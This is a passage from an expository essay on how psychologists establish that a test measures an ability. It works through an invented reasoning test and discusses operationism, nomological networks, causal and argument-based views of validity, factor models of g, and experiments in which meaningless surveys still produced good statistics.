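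There is also a limit to what experts can stipulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), the philosopher Jeffrey Ketland argued against Carnap that, on the standard account of meaning, the Ramsey sentence can be true when the theory is false. This can happen when the word being defined already has a meaning. Suppose success on all three kinds of item turns out to come from the capacity to hold several things in mind at once. The Ramsey sentence is then true, because something plays the role, but that capacity isn't what people ordinarily call reasoning. If R keeps its ordinary meaning, the theory is false, and so is the Carnap sentence.

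Test designers can use "reasoning" in a new sense if they say so, but then they can't rely on the old sense when they interpret the scores. A neutral name such as "capacity R" would keep readers from assuming that someone with a high score can follow an argument in a newspaper.

### Five separate claims

When people say that the 40 items are a valid test of reasoning, they may be making any of five claims.

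| Claim | Example | Can judges settle it without test results? |
|---|---|---|
| The definition is reasonable | "Working out what follows from given information" is a clear and useful definition of reasoning | Partly. They can settle whether it is clear, but its usefulness depends on evidence |
| The items match the definition | Number series, analogies and syllogisms all ask people to work out what follows | Largely |
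| An attribute fits the definition | Ana has an ability that she uses on all three kinds of item | No |
| That attribute produces the score differences | Ana beats her brother because she has more of the ability | No |
| The scores support a given use | A company can use the scores to choose a model for checking contracts | Partly. They can settle which mistakes the company could tolerate, but not how often the model will make them |

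Any of these claims can be false while the ones above it are true. Judges might agree on a sensible definition and then find that the items leave out half of it. The items might match the definition even though people solve each kind of item in an unrelated way. Ana and her brother might have the ability to the same degree and differ only in how fast they read. The ability would then be real, but it wouldn't explain why their scores differ. The scores might also reflect differences in reasoning and still be a poor guide to how well someone checks contracts, if that mostly requires legal knowledge.

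A test can also be useful when no single attribute fits the definition. If the scores predict marks in a logic course, a college may have a reason to use them even if they reflect a combination of unrelated skills. But successful prediction would not justify the college's claiming to have found the ability described in the definition.

### Defining an ability by its test

Some scientists have tried to avoid the existence claim by defining a concept as whatever the test measures. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring remarked that intelligence is what the tests test. Four years later the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept is synonymous with the set of operations scientists use to measure it. This view, called operationism, became very influential in psychology, but most philosophers and psychologists now regard it as extreme and outdated.

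Defining an ability as a test score solves the problem of showing that the items match the definition and that the attribute exists. Suppose "reasoning" simply means the number of correct answers on the 40 items. The items then match by definition, and the attribute exists because the number does. If Ana scores 31, we can say she has 31 points' worth of reasoning without asking what produced her score. The definition also follows the logicians' rule, since we could replace "reasoning" with "number of correct answers" everywhere.

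The disadvantage is that very little follows from a score. A test with one syllogism replaced would strictly be measuring something else under the same name. We couldn't say that a headache made the test underestimate Ana, since her score that day would be the attribute itself. The philosopher Donald Gillies raised the same problem for thermometers in 1972. If each type of thermometer defines its own concept, no type can measure temperature more accurately than another.

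Psychologists today usually mean something weaker by an operational definition. According to *Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023), they treat it as an observable indicator of a construct that always includes more than the indicator covers. So a researcher who "operationalises reasoning as the score on 40 items" normally still believes that the score indicates something beyond itself, and still has to show that it does. Cronbach and Meehl thought that construct validation was necessary only for attributes that are "not 'operationally defined'". They would have exempted a researcher who meant only the score, but few researchers do.

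Philosophers who defend operational definitions today claim less than Bridgman did. They think it is sometimes sensible to define a concept by a test, and that the definition can be temporary. For example, a psychologist in the early twentieth century might have put together a set of problems involving memory, vocabulary and arithmetic without knowing whether success on them came from one skill, a cluster of skills, schooling or practice at taking tests. She could guess, or she could say that for now "intelligence" will mean performance on her test. The definition lets her postpone claims about any real attribute behind the scores until she has evidence. She also has a reason to choose that name, because people ordinarily think intelligence has something to do with solving problems.

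One worry about defining intelligence by a test is that the psychologist could define it however she liked. If her scores failed to correlate with school marks, she could change the test until they did and announce that intelligence predicts school marks. Defenders reply that an operational concept still has to meet criteria like Carnap's. Researchers should keep it if it helps them discover regularities, and otherwise revise or drop it. This is a good reply, but it depends on the concept being fruitful, which only evidence can establish. It also leaves the psychologist unable to say, for now, that people with high scores have more of anything except success on her test.

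Others would drop operational definitions. *Re-assessing the role of operational definitions in psychology*, a preprint, argues that many modern statistical models already depart from the assumptions behind operational definitions, and that this lets researchers measure constructs better. In this approach, a construct is a latent variable in a model of what produces people's behavior. Such a definition again contains factual claims, because people may not behave as the model implies.

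### What remains of Rossiter's argument

Rossiter kept the definition of an ability separate from the items, so he was not an operationist in Bridgman's sense. This separation suggests his best reply to the arguments above. He could reply that even if a definition contains factual claims, comparing the items with it is still a matter of meaning. On this view, other people can investigate whether the ability exists, and the person who validates the measure only has to check that it measures that ability and not another.

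Comparing a test's items with the definition of an ability is a different task from finding out whether the ability exists, and the comparison has to come first. Nobody can look for an ability without knowing what would count as finding it, and a study of the wrong items would be wasted however good its statistics were. Because the tasks are different, judges can assess a test of something that may not exist. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Given what the word meant, they could have agreed correctly on which experiments were suitable for measuring it. But phlogiston didn't exist, so none of those experiments would have measured it.

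That is a problem for Rossiter's use of "valid". He accepts that a measure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and an experiment cannot measure a substance that isn't there. He could use "valid" to mean only that the items match the definition, but this would be another stipulation, and so neither true nor false. We could then know that a test was valid without knowing whether it measured anything.

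Whether an item fits a definition also depends less on the item's meaning alone for abilities than for beliefs. For example, the series 2, 6, 12, 20 is a problem that people might solve by reasoning, but it doesn't say anything about reasoning. If the definition only lists types of task, judges can check that number series are on the list. If it describes reasoning as working out what follows from given information, judges also have to assume that people work out the next number rather than remember it.

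## What would show that an ability exists as described?

The test developers need evidence that people have the ability they defined and that it accounts for scores on the 40-item test. Testing specialists disagree about what kind of evidence would be enough. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked researchers to test predictions from a theory of the ability. Denny Borsboom and his co-authors want to know what causes the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane look for a sound argument from the scores to their proposed interpretations and uses.

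### Predictions from a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl thought that scientists explain what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called a connected set of such laws a nomological network. Some laws link constructs to each other, and others link constructs to observable things. The laws may be rough tendencies, but some must lead to predictions that a study could contradict. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

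The authors of the reasoning test might start with four laws:

- Reasoning improves between the ages of 8 and 18.
- People who reason well learn logic faster.
- Reasoning has little to do with typing speed.
- Practising one kind of puzzle does not improve reasoning.

If the test measures reasoning, 18-year-olds should outscore 8-year-olds. Scores should predict marks in a logic course and be nearly unrelated to typing speed. People who take a weekend course in number series should gain nothing on the analogies and syllogisms. A predicted correlation can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because some young children should do better than some older ones.

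People who disagree about the network can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others, and another who also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. So test developers have to publish their network, and anyone who rejects it has to validate the test again for their own purposes.

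Cronbach and Meehl also wanted to know how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36%. The share is then between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more useful to someone choosing a test than a statement that the test is valid.

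Results can change what researchers take the construct to be. In another of their examples, a tester tries to measure intelligence with seven tasks, including vocabulary, arithmetic and reaction time. Only four of them correlate with each other, so she decides that intelligence is skill with words. Low scorers turn out to misread complicated directions and to fall for bad arguments, which fits that definition. Then a task with coloured blocks, explained entirely in mime, correlates with the same four, and she has to reconsider what they measure. She would not have learned this by comparing her items with her first definition.

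One objection is that a failed prediction does not show what went wrong. If scores on the reasoning test did not predict marks in the logic course, the test might not measure reasoning, the network might be wrong because marks depend mainly on doing the homework, or the study might be at fault, for instance because only strong students enrolled. Cronbach and Meehl describe all three possibilities. They advise researchers to consider how well earlier evidence supports the test and the network, and to collect fresh data after changing either. They are stricter with test users, who they say should not base final decisions on a test while such a conflict is unresolved. Their reply is good, since every science has to decide what to blame when a prediction fails.

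The objection that psychology's networks are too weak to single out one attribute is harder to answer. Borsboom imagines a network in which intelligence is associated with more general knowledge and less crime. Many other attributes would fit that description. The four laws about reasoning have the same weakness, because they might also hold for the capacity to keep several things in mind at once, so the test could pass all four checks while measuring memory.

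Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's nomological networks are vague. They thought we would know precisely what anxiety is only when we knew all the laws about it. Until then, researchers can rule out rival explanations by adding more varied predictions. For example, letting people take notes should help those with poor memories more than those who reason badly. Borsboom replies that a psychologist without a network can still suspect that a test measures intelligence. The psychologist means some real attribute, and could be right about it before anyone has worked out its laws. A later article, *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, recommends replacing nomological networks with what it calls pragmatic theories, and evaluating theories separately from validating tests.

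### Differences that cause differences

Borsboom and colleagues drop the network from the definition of validity and require only that the attribute exists and that variations in it cause variations in the scores. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, gives an even simpler definition, in which a test is valid for an attribute if it is true that its scores measure that attribute.

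Borsboom insists that an attribute must cause the scores that measure it, because scores can correlate highly with an attribute they do not measure. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on the size and distance of the discharge, but a device that records the thunder does not measure the light. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales do not measure height. Correlations also depend on which people or objects are measured. In a set of rods that are all the same length, a metre stick's readings cannot correlate with length, even though the stick still measures it.

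On this account, the best evidence for the reasoning test would come from changing people's reasoning and seeing whether their scores change. Cronbach and Meehl mention a study of this sort, in which the psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He argued that the mazes were the better measure of planning. His conclusion depends on the surgery having damaged planning rather than something else people need for mazes.

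The same difficulty would arise with the reasoning test. If a course in drawing conclusions raised scores on all three kinds of item, the test's designers would still have to show that the course had improved reasoning and not confidence or concentration. Borsboom accepts that such claims are hard to prove or refute. But he distinguishes validity, a property that a test has or lacks, from validation, the work of finding out whether the test has it. In the same way, we can explain what it means for a statement to be true without having a general method for discovering truths.

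We think this distinction is right, and it removes part of the disagreement. Cronbach and Meehl's predictions can be evidence that Borsboom's two conditions hold without being part of the definition of validity. His definition also explains why this evidence matters, since a rival explanation of the scores is a different account of what caused them.

However, on Borsboom's definition a test is either valid or not. Suppose reasoning caused a small part of the differences in scores and reading speed caused the rest. The test would meet both conditions for validity, although Ana might have beaten her brother only by reading faster. Borsboom leaves the question of how well a test measures to other parts of psychometrics, but a college choosing students would need that answer too.

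A further objection is that differences between people need not reveal a process within any one of them. For example, faster typists may make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, even though each typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Borsboom accepts this objection and claims only that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores. He thinks it would be wrong to say that John's intelligence causes John's score.

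The limited claim, that differences in reasoning cause differences in scores, is easier to defend, but many people mean more than that when they call something an ability. The claim could be true even if Ana and her brother solved the items in quite different ways. If researchers define reasoning as something inside each person that produces correct answers, they also need evidence about how individuals solve the items.

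### An argument from the score to a decision

Messick and Kane both worked on educational tests, where people use scores to make decisions. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick applies validity to the meaning someone gives to a test's scores and to any action they take as a result, rather than to the test itself. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) asks users to first set out the inferences and assumptions that lead from a person's answers to a conclusion or decision. He counts an interpretation or use as valid if they state it clearly and support it with appropriate evidence.

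Suppose a law firm wants to hire Ana to check contracts because she scored 31 on the reasoning test. Its argument might run:

1. Ana's 31 points are a correct record of her answers.
2. She would score about the same on another 40 items of these kinds.
3. She would do so because she reasons well, as the authors define reasoning.
4. People who reason well in this sense are good at finding mistakes in contracts.
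5. Choosing staff by their scores works better than the alternatives, such as giving applicants a contract to check.

Each step needs its own evidence. The firm can support step 2 by giving people a second set of items, but that would not provide evidence about contracts. If step 4 fails, the firm will know which inference to give up.

Messick describes two ways in which scores can mislead. A test may leave out part of the construct, as the reasoning test would if the definition of reasoning included weighing uncertain evidence. Or something outside the construct may affect the scores. For example, long, complicated wording would make the items harder for people still learning English, and an item would be easier for people who had seen it before. Messick thinks both problems occur to some degree in every test.

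He also lists six aspects of construct validity, which users can check to see whether an argument has gaps:

- content: whether the items are relevant and cover the construct
- substance: whether people use the processes that the theory describes
- structure: whether the scoring fits the way the parts of the construct combine
- generalisability: whether the results hold for other tasks, groups and occasions
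- external relations: whether scores relate as expected to other measures
- consequences: what happens when people use the scores

Messick shows how the list can help by applying it to one of Kane's examples, a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. He noticed that none of the seven assumptions Kane had examined concerned the scoring structure. A student could make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another and enter calculus without a skill she needed. The reasoning test would allow the same thing if it had 20 number series, 10 analogies and 10 syllogisms. The law firm would surely want to know that Ana could reach 31 by getting all the series and analogies right but only one syllogism.

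Critics say that Messick and Kane use "validity" to cover too many questions. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word now refers to two incompatible concerns, support for what scores mean and support for how people use them. Messick argues that judgements about tests always involve values, so it is better to discuss them openly, but he does not think a bad outcome automatically makes a test invalid. If the firm rejected many people who were still learning English, the test would be at fault if its wording was too complicated for them, but the firm would face a policy question, not a measurement one, if the scores reflected real differences in reasoning.

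That distinction is sensible, but it suggests that Cizek is right to separate the question of what a test measures from the question of whether it is useful. Someone who hears that the test is "valid for hiring" cannot tell whether it measures reasoning or merely identifies good employees.

The other complaint is that the approach does little to establish what the construct is. Borsboom makes this point with an invented test whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the results as measuring no psychological attribute. This interpretation is clear and easy to support, so it is valid under this approach, even though the test measures nothing. Defenders can answer that test users normally want to claim that the scores measure something. But as Borsboom says, whether that claim is true depends on the attribute and what it does.

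Kane's approach has an advantage for people who only want useful predictions, because they can leave out step 3. That step is still necessary if the test is called "reasoning".

### When correlations replace theory

All these writers allow many kinds of evidence, but researchers often rely on a few correlations. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with a nomological network. As a result, he says, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

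The philosophers Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, make a related criticism of well-being questionnaires. They think construct validation is good in theory. Researchers start with a rough idea of happiness and a rough way to measure it, then use each, along with everything else they know, to correct the other, much as physicists did with temperature. But Alexandrova and Haybron find the procedure "theory avoidant" in practice, because researchers look for plausible correlations and neglect the question of what well-being is.

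The Satisfaction with Life Scale, for example, has five items. When its developers tested it, a single statistical factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the answers. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores correlated 0.43 with ratings from an interview about how active they were and how far they directed their own learning. Psychologists consider a correlation of that size adequate. But almost everything to do with well-being correlates with almost everything else, so two scales could both pass such checks and still be based on conflicting ideas of what makes a life go well.

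Alexandrova and Haybron show that this happens in research on well-being. People's overall judgements of their lives correlate more strongly with material prosperity, while reports of their feelings correlate more strongly with being treated with respect, having friends to count on and learning new things. Some researchers prefer the overall judgements because they respond more to income and good government. But if well-being consists of pleasant feelings, as hedonists believe, the reports of feelings may be the better measure, and income may matter less than those researchers expected. The correlations cannot settle this dispute because it is about which correlations a good measure should have.

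Correlations can also determine what goes into a questionnaire. PANAS, a 20-item mood scale, began as a long list of English mood words, which its developers shortened using factor analysis. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety. Alexandrova and Haybron grant that the scale may still be useful, and say they are illustrating a risk and have not tried to count how often it occurs.

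They recommend that researchers also ask whether a measure captures what is important about the construct, since well-being is worth having. This recommendation does not apply directly to tests of ability, but their point about correlations does. Suppose one reasoning test consisted mostly of number series and another mostly of syllogisms. Scores on both might correlate plausibly with age and school marks, yet Ana might score higher than her brother on one and lower on the other. To choose between the tests, we would need a theory of what people do when they reason.

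### How people arrive at their answers

Cronbach and Meehl thought that watching people work was one of the best informal ways to learn what a test measures. If students often fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score does not show that they are bad at mathematics. A Navy aptitude test they mention turned out to involve two abilities, picturing objects in space and reasoning mathematically. A test of interpreting data did measure reasoning, but scores also depended heavily on how readily people answered "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the item was about.

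Messick asks for evidence of the mental processes people use, in addition to expert judgement. Researchers can gather this evidence by asking people to think aloud, recording their eye movements, timing each part of a task or building a computer model of the task. No one method is enough. For example, people who think aloud may leave out steps they are not aware of, and a slow answer does not show which step took the time.

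The psychologist Susan Embretson named this work "construct representation" in 1983 and gave it a central place in validation. As Messick describes it, a researcher divides a task into the processes it requires and combines them in a model of how people perform it. The researcher then examines how far people's answers depend on each process, and on their strategies and knowledge.

Someone solving a number series might compare neighbouring numbers, guess a rule, check it against the rest of the series and use it to calculate the next number. An experimenter could tell half the participants the rule. If they made hardly any mistakes, the difficulty must be in finding the rule. If they did no better than the other half, the item would mostly be a test of calculation.

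### Predicting which items are hard

Jackson Stenner and Malbert Smith turned this idea into a test of the theory behind a measure. Someone who knows what an ability is should know what makes a task demand more of it, and so should be able to predict how hard people will find a new item. If her predictions fail, she does not yet understand what the test measures, even if its items correlate well.

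Suppose the authors of the reasoning test believe that number series are hard because people have to find the rules behind them. In 3, 7, 11, 15, there is one rule, which is to add 4. In 2, 6, 12, 20, there are two: add a number, and make that number 2 larger each time. In a trial, 90% of adults solve the items with one rule and 75% solve those with two. The odds of success are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the extra rule has divided the odds by 3. If every further rule does the same, then for an item with r rules

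odds of a correct answer = 27 / 3^r

With three rules the odds are 1 to 1, and with four they are 1 to 3. The authors must therefore expect 50% of similar adults to solve items with three rules, and 25% to solve items with four. They write new items and give them to another group. Here are some invented results:

| Series | Rules | Predicted correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 14, 19 | 1: add 5 | 90% | 91% |
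| 5, 6, 9, 14 | 2: add 1, then 2 more each time | 75% | 76% |
| 3, 7, 16, 35 | 3: double, add 1, then add 1 more each time | 50% | 48% |
| 317, 744, 1171, 1598 | 1: add 427 | 90% | 60% |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 | 2: add 3, then 2 more each time | 75% | 95% |

The first three results support the theory, especially the third, because the authors had never tried an item with three rules. The last two results do not support it. Adding 427 is a simple rule, but people make mistakes in the arithmetic, and many adults recognise 1, 4, 9, 16 as the square numbers without having to work anything out. A judge who compared these items with the definition might have approved all five, since the task in each is to say what follows from the numbers given.

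The authors could remove the two items or add the size of the numbers to their equation. The new equation might predict difficulty better, but it would imply that the test partly measures arithmetic. Whether that is acceptable depends on their definition of reasoning. They would also need to test the new equation on new items, because they would have chosen it to fit these results.

More rules also mean more to remember, so a theory about memory might predict the same percentages, and accurate predictions would not prove that the items require reasoning. Researchers could test this by letting people write down the differences between the numbers. If the items with three rules then became almost as easy as those with one, memory would be the better explanation.

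Even a complete theory of difficulty would explain why some items are harder than others, but not why Ana scores higher than her brother. He may find the rules as quickly as she does and then make arithmetic mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving both of them new series with the rules printed beside the numbers. Ana's lead should almost disappear if it came from finding rules, and remain if it came from arithmetic.

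## Can correlations between scores reveal an ability?

Researchers usually try to explain why some people outscore others by giving many people several tests and checking whether those who do well on one also do well on the rest. Scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a single ability is the reason.

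### What a single ability predicts

Suppose several hundred adults take the analogies, the number series and the syllogisms as separate tests, along with a set of puzzles made of abstract figures. If one ability lies behind all four scores and nothing else links them, the reflective model implies that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Let the loadings be 0.8 for the analogies, 0.7 for the number series, 0.6 for the syllogisms and 0.5 for the puzzles. The correlations should then be:

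| | 2. Number series | 3. Syllogisms | 4. Figure puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analogies | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 2. Number series | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 3. Syllogisms | | | 0.30 |

Researchers see only the correlations, but they can still test the model. There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs, and for each way they can multiply the two correlations:

r12·r34 = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168

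r13·r24 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168

r14·r23 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Each product contains all four loadings exactly once, so the three products must be equal whatever the loadings are. The psychologist Charles Spearman used this to support his theory of a general factor of intelligence, now known as g. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) reports that Spearman calculated the differences between such products throughout his tables of correlations, expecting them to be close to zero.

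The prediction can fail. If many people solve both the syllogisms and the puzzles by picturing shapes, those two tests might correlate 0.50 instead of 0.30. The first product would then be 0.28, while the others stayed at 0.168. No set of four loadings could produce those correlations, so more than a single ability would have to link the tests.

Three tests provide almost no check on the model, because three loadings can match nearly any three positive correlations. The first loading comes from λ1² = r12·r13/r23, and the correlations count against the model only if a loading comes out above 1. Total scores on the three parts of the reasoning test would therefore be poor evidence for a single ability. Using the 40 separate items is a much stricter test, since 40 loadings have to account for 780 correlations. Correlations also vary by chance from sample to sample, so researchers check whether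 the mismatches between the model's correlations and the observed ones are larger than chance would explain.

### The same correlations without a common ability

Even a perfect match does not show that a single ability exists. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) points out that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised this as early as 1914. Thomson imagined that the mind contains many small processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. In the simplest version, a person's score is the sum of the bonds that the test uses, and a person's strength in one bond is unrelated to their strength in another.

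Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, and the four tests use any given bond with probabilities of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. The analogies then use about 640 bonds and the number series about 490. Because the selections are independent, the two tests share about 0.64 × 0.49 × 1,000 bonds, or 314. If people vary equally on every bond, the correlation between two tests is the number of bonds they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes:

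314 / √(640 × 490) = 0.56

With N bonds in all, the expected correlation of tests i and j is

p_i·p_j·N / √(p_i·N · p_j·N) = √(p_i·p_j)

The square roots of the four probabilities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so this formula gives the same six correlations as the table, and the three products are again equal. But only about 28 of the 1,000 bonds contribute to all four tests. Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, recalled feeling "something near panic" when he first saw Thomson's result.

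Tredoux thinks the panic was unnecessary. He argues that bonds which can contribute to any test are already pieces of general ability, and that the share of bonds a test uses is the same thing as Spearman's loading. He has a point, because if we add up all 1,000 bonds for each person, the total has an expected correlation of 0.8 with the analogies, 0.7 with the number series, and so on, as g would.

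But this total is a sum of separate bonds, as in a formative model, so two people with the same total might be strong in different ones. If "reasoning" means a single internal capacity that produces success on all these problems, nobody in Thomson's imaginary population has it. If it means only being generally better at such problems than others, Thomson's people do differ in reasoning. The correlations cannot show whether people differ in reasoning in the first sense or only in the second. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later comparison of the two models, describes them as "statistically indistinguishable", although they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

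### Skills that help one another grow

A third explanation comes from van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They suggest that mental skills start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other to develop. A child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies let her use her memory more efficiently. They call this mutualism, after the relationship between species that benefit one another, and they adapted their equation from ecology:

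dx_i/dt = a_i·x_i·(1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i·Σ M_ij·x_j·x_i/K_i

Here x_i is the level of skill i at a given time, a_i is how fast it grows, and K_i is the level it would reach on its own. The weight M_ij is how much skill j helps skill i, and the sum runs over all the other skills. The first term describes growth that slows down as the skill approaches its limit, and the second adds the help from other skills. When growth stops, the equation reduces to

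x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij·x_j

so each skill ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. When they drew the limits independently and let no skill help another, the correlations were close to zero. When they let every skill help every other slightly, by setting each M_ij to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single-factor model fitted well, although the limits were still independent. They got almost the same results when no skill helped another but the limits were correlated, which is closer to what believers in g have in mind.

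Each skill is raised by 15 others, each with a weight of 0.05, so in the final equation a person's average skill equals her average limit plus 0.75 times her average skill. Her average skill is therefore four times her average limit, while the gaps between her own skills hardly change. As a result, small differences between people in their average limits become large differences in all their skills. One person may do well because of high limits on memory, and another because of high limits on language.

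Models of real intelligence test scores usually require several correlated factors, and mutualism can produce those as well. In one simulation, skills within each of four groups helped one another more than they helped skills in other groups, which produced four correlated factors with a general factor above them. When all skills help each other equally, the mutualism model is equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings, but when skills help each other in a circle, it is not equivalent to any factor model.

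### Telling the explanations apart

More correlations of the same kind may not distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could help. Suppose a course raises people's reasoning by half a standard deviation, the usual unit for the spread of scores. If a single ability links the four tests, their scores should rise in proportion to the loadings, by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations. If Thomson was right and the course strengthens only some bonds, the gains should depend on which tests use those bonds. If the mutualist account is right, training one skill should raise that skill first and the others later, while they are still developing. A course that taught only tricks for number series would raise only the number series scores, which is compatible with all three explanations.

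In a 1949 study, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test scores in their first three years and their scores at 18. The correlation with scores at 18 rose during childhood and was quite high by age 11. Van der Maas and colleagues count this in favour of mutualism, because in their model people's starting levels have no effect on where they end up. But a test for a two-year-old contains very different tasks from a test for an adult, so the two may measure different things, which weakens this evidence.

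Van der Maas and colleagues also argue that if g is one quantity, such as the brain's processing speed, researchers should eventually be able to identify it. Researchers had proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size, among others, but had not agreed on a single cause. This is a reason to take the alternatives seriously, though an undiscovered single cause may still exist.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two well-known defenders of g, used other kinds of evidence against Thomson. They pointed out that brain damage sometimes causes very specific problems, whereas damage to widely shared bonds should affect many abilities at once. They also noted that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks seem to have a lot in common. These objections are reasonable, but they depend on guesses about which tests share which bonds.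 Thomson never specified this, and Jensen considered the theory too vague to refute directly.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of notes, suggests another possible test. If researchers could remove the noise from people's scores, for instance by averaging over many versions of each test, then under the one-factor model a single number would determine all four of a person's scores. Thomson's model doesn't restrict the scores this way when there are more bonds than tests. However, many believers in g accept that each test also requires some skill of its own, which would loosen the restriction in their model too.

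Rigdon and colleagues recommend that researchers consider several models before collecting data, so that they have an alternative if the first one fails. They think assuming that whatever is not reflective must be formative is almost as harmful as assuming that everything is reflective. Neither kind of model, for example, describes skills that help each other grow.

### Good statistics from meaningless questions

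In 2017 Andrew Maul published three surveys designed to measure nothing. For the first, he took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the word "intelligence" with "gavagai". His 400 respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The second survey used scrambled Latin placeholder text as its items. The third had no statements, only item numbers and answer options.

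The results were excellent by the usual standards. For the gavagai items, coefficient alpha was 0.91, and two correlated factors accounted for 99% of the items' shared variance. Alpha was 0.96 for both the Latin and the empty items, and a single factor accounted for 92% of the shared variance in the Latin items and 98% in the empty ones. Gavagai scores also correlated 0.41 with scores on the original questionnaire about intelligence. Maul concluded that researchers should expect results like these from survey data by default and not treat them as evidence that a questionnaire measures anything.

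Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, doubted that the gavagai items measured nothing. Each respondent may have filled in a meaning and then answered every item with that meaning in mind. The items were also nearly interchangeable, and people tend to give the same answer to the same question. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have been more worried if items on different subjects had produced such good statistics. In their experience, researchers usually have to work hard to get items that fit a single factor.

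In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias and colleagues (2020) repeated the first survey with 610 people and asked them whether they had given "gavagai" a meaning. About 81% had. Among the 77 people who took it to mean intelligence, gavagai scores correlated 0.94 with scores on the original questionnaire. The correlation was 0.65 among those who took it to mean personality, and 0.21 among the 114 who gave it no meaning. Alpha was only 0.55 in the group that gave it no meaning. So the moderate correlation in the whole sample came from mixing people who had interpreted the questions differently.

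People find it harder to fill in a meaning when every word is nonsense. In a second study, 548 people rated how well seven invented adjectives, including "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. They also rated themselves on seven real adjectives for extraversion, such as "talkative", and responded to seven statements chosen in earlier research because they hardly correlated. The invented adjectives had an alpha of 0.89, nearly as high as the 0.91 for the real ones. The invented adjectives also fitted a one-factor model much better, reaching 0.99 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.85 for the extraversion adjectives. The unrelated statements produced no factor, as Rhemtulla and colleagues had predicted for items on different subjects.

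Arias and colleagues then compared the one-factor model with a model that sorts people into separate groups. For the invented adjectives, three groups fitted better than one factor. About half the respondents spread their answers over the scale, 41% mostly chose "very inaccurate", and 8% mostly chose the middle. The answers looked like degrees of a trait only because the analysis had combined these three habits. For the extraversion adjectives, the one-factor model fitted better than the groups.

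Careless respondents may have made Maul's results worse. Maul recruited his respondents on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and Kay (2025) concludes that data collected there "simply cannot be trusted". But Arias and colleagues used a different service and still got good statistics from nonsense.

Factor analysis can produce factors that are easy to name even when the scores are random. In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) took numbers from a book of random numbers and treated them as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits, assigning the trait names arbitrarily. Their analysis reduced the 20 traits to nine factors that accounted for 71% of the variance. They called one factor "fascism" because it combined low scores for "sensitive" and "democratic" with high scores for "responsible".

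This happened because twenty traits form 190 pairs, and with only 50 people, chance alone should give nine or ten of those pairs a correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction. The analysis groups these chance correlations into factors, and an imaginative researcher can explain them. Armstrong and Soelberg proposed three ways to catch the mistake. Researchers can split the sample in two and check whether the same factors appear in both halves, write down the factors they expect before they look, or run the same analysis on random numbers and compare the results. Of the 46 published studies they examined, 21 reported no evidence of either reliability or validity.

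In *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, Armstrong (1967) applied factor analysis to data whose underlying factors he knew. The analysis explained much of the variance but failed to identify those factors. Preacher and MacCallum later responded to this example by urging researchers to give up the popular default recipe for factor analysis, nicknamed "Little Jiffy", and choose methods suited to their data.

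These experiments show that a high alpha and a well-fitting factor are not enough to establish that a test measures something. Evidence from scores can still be useful, since it took more evidence of that kind to work out what had happened. Splitting the sample would have exposed the random numbers, and a comparison with other models exposed the invented adjectives. Rossiter could fairly reply that anyone who read Maul's items would have rejected them immediately, but reading the items would not have revealed how people answered them.

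It is also harder to get a high score on an ability test by habit, because someone who always picks the first option will get many items wrong. But near-identical items could still give the test a high alpha.

### Comparing abilities and methods together

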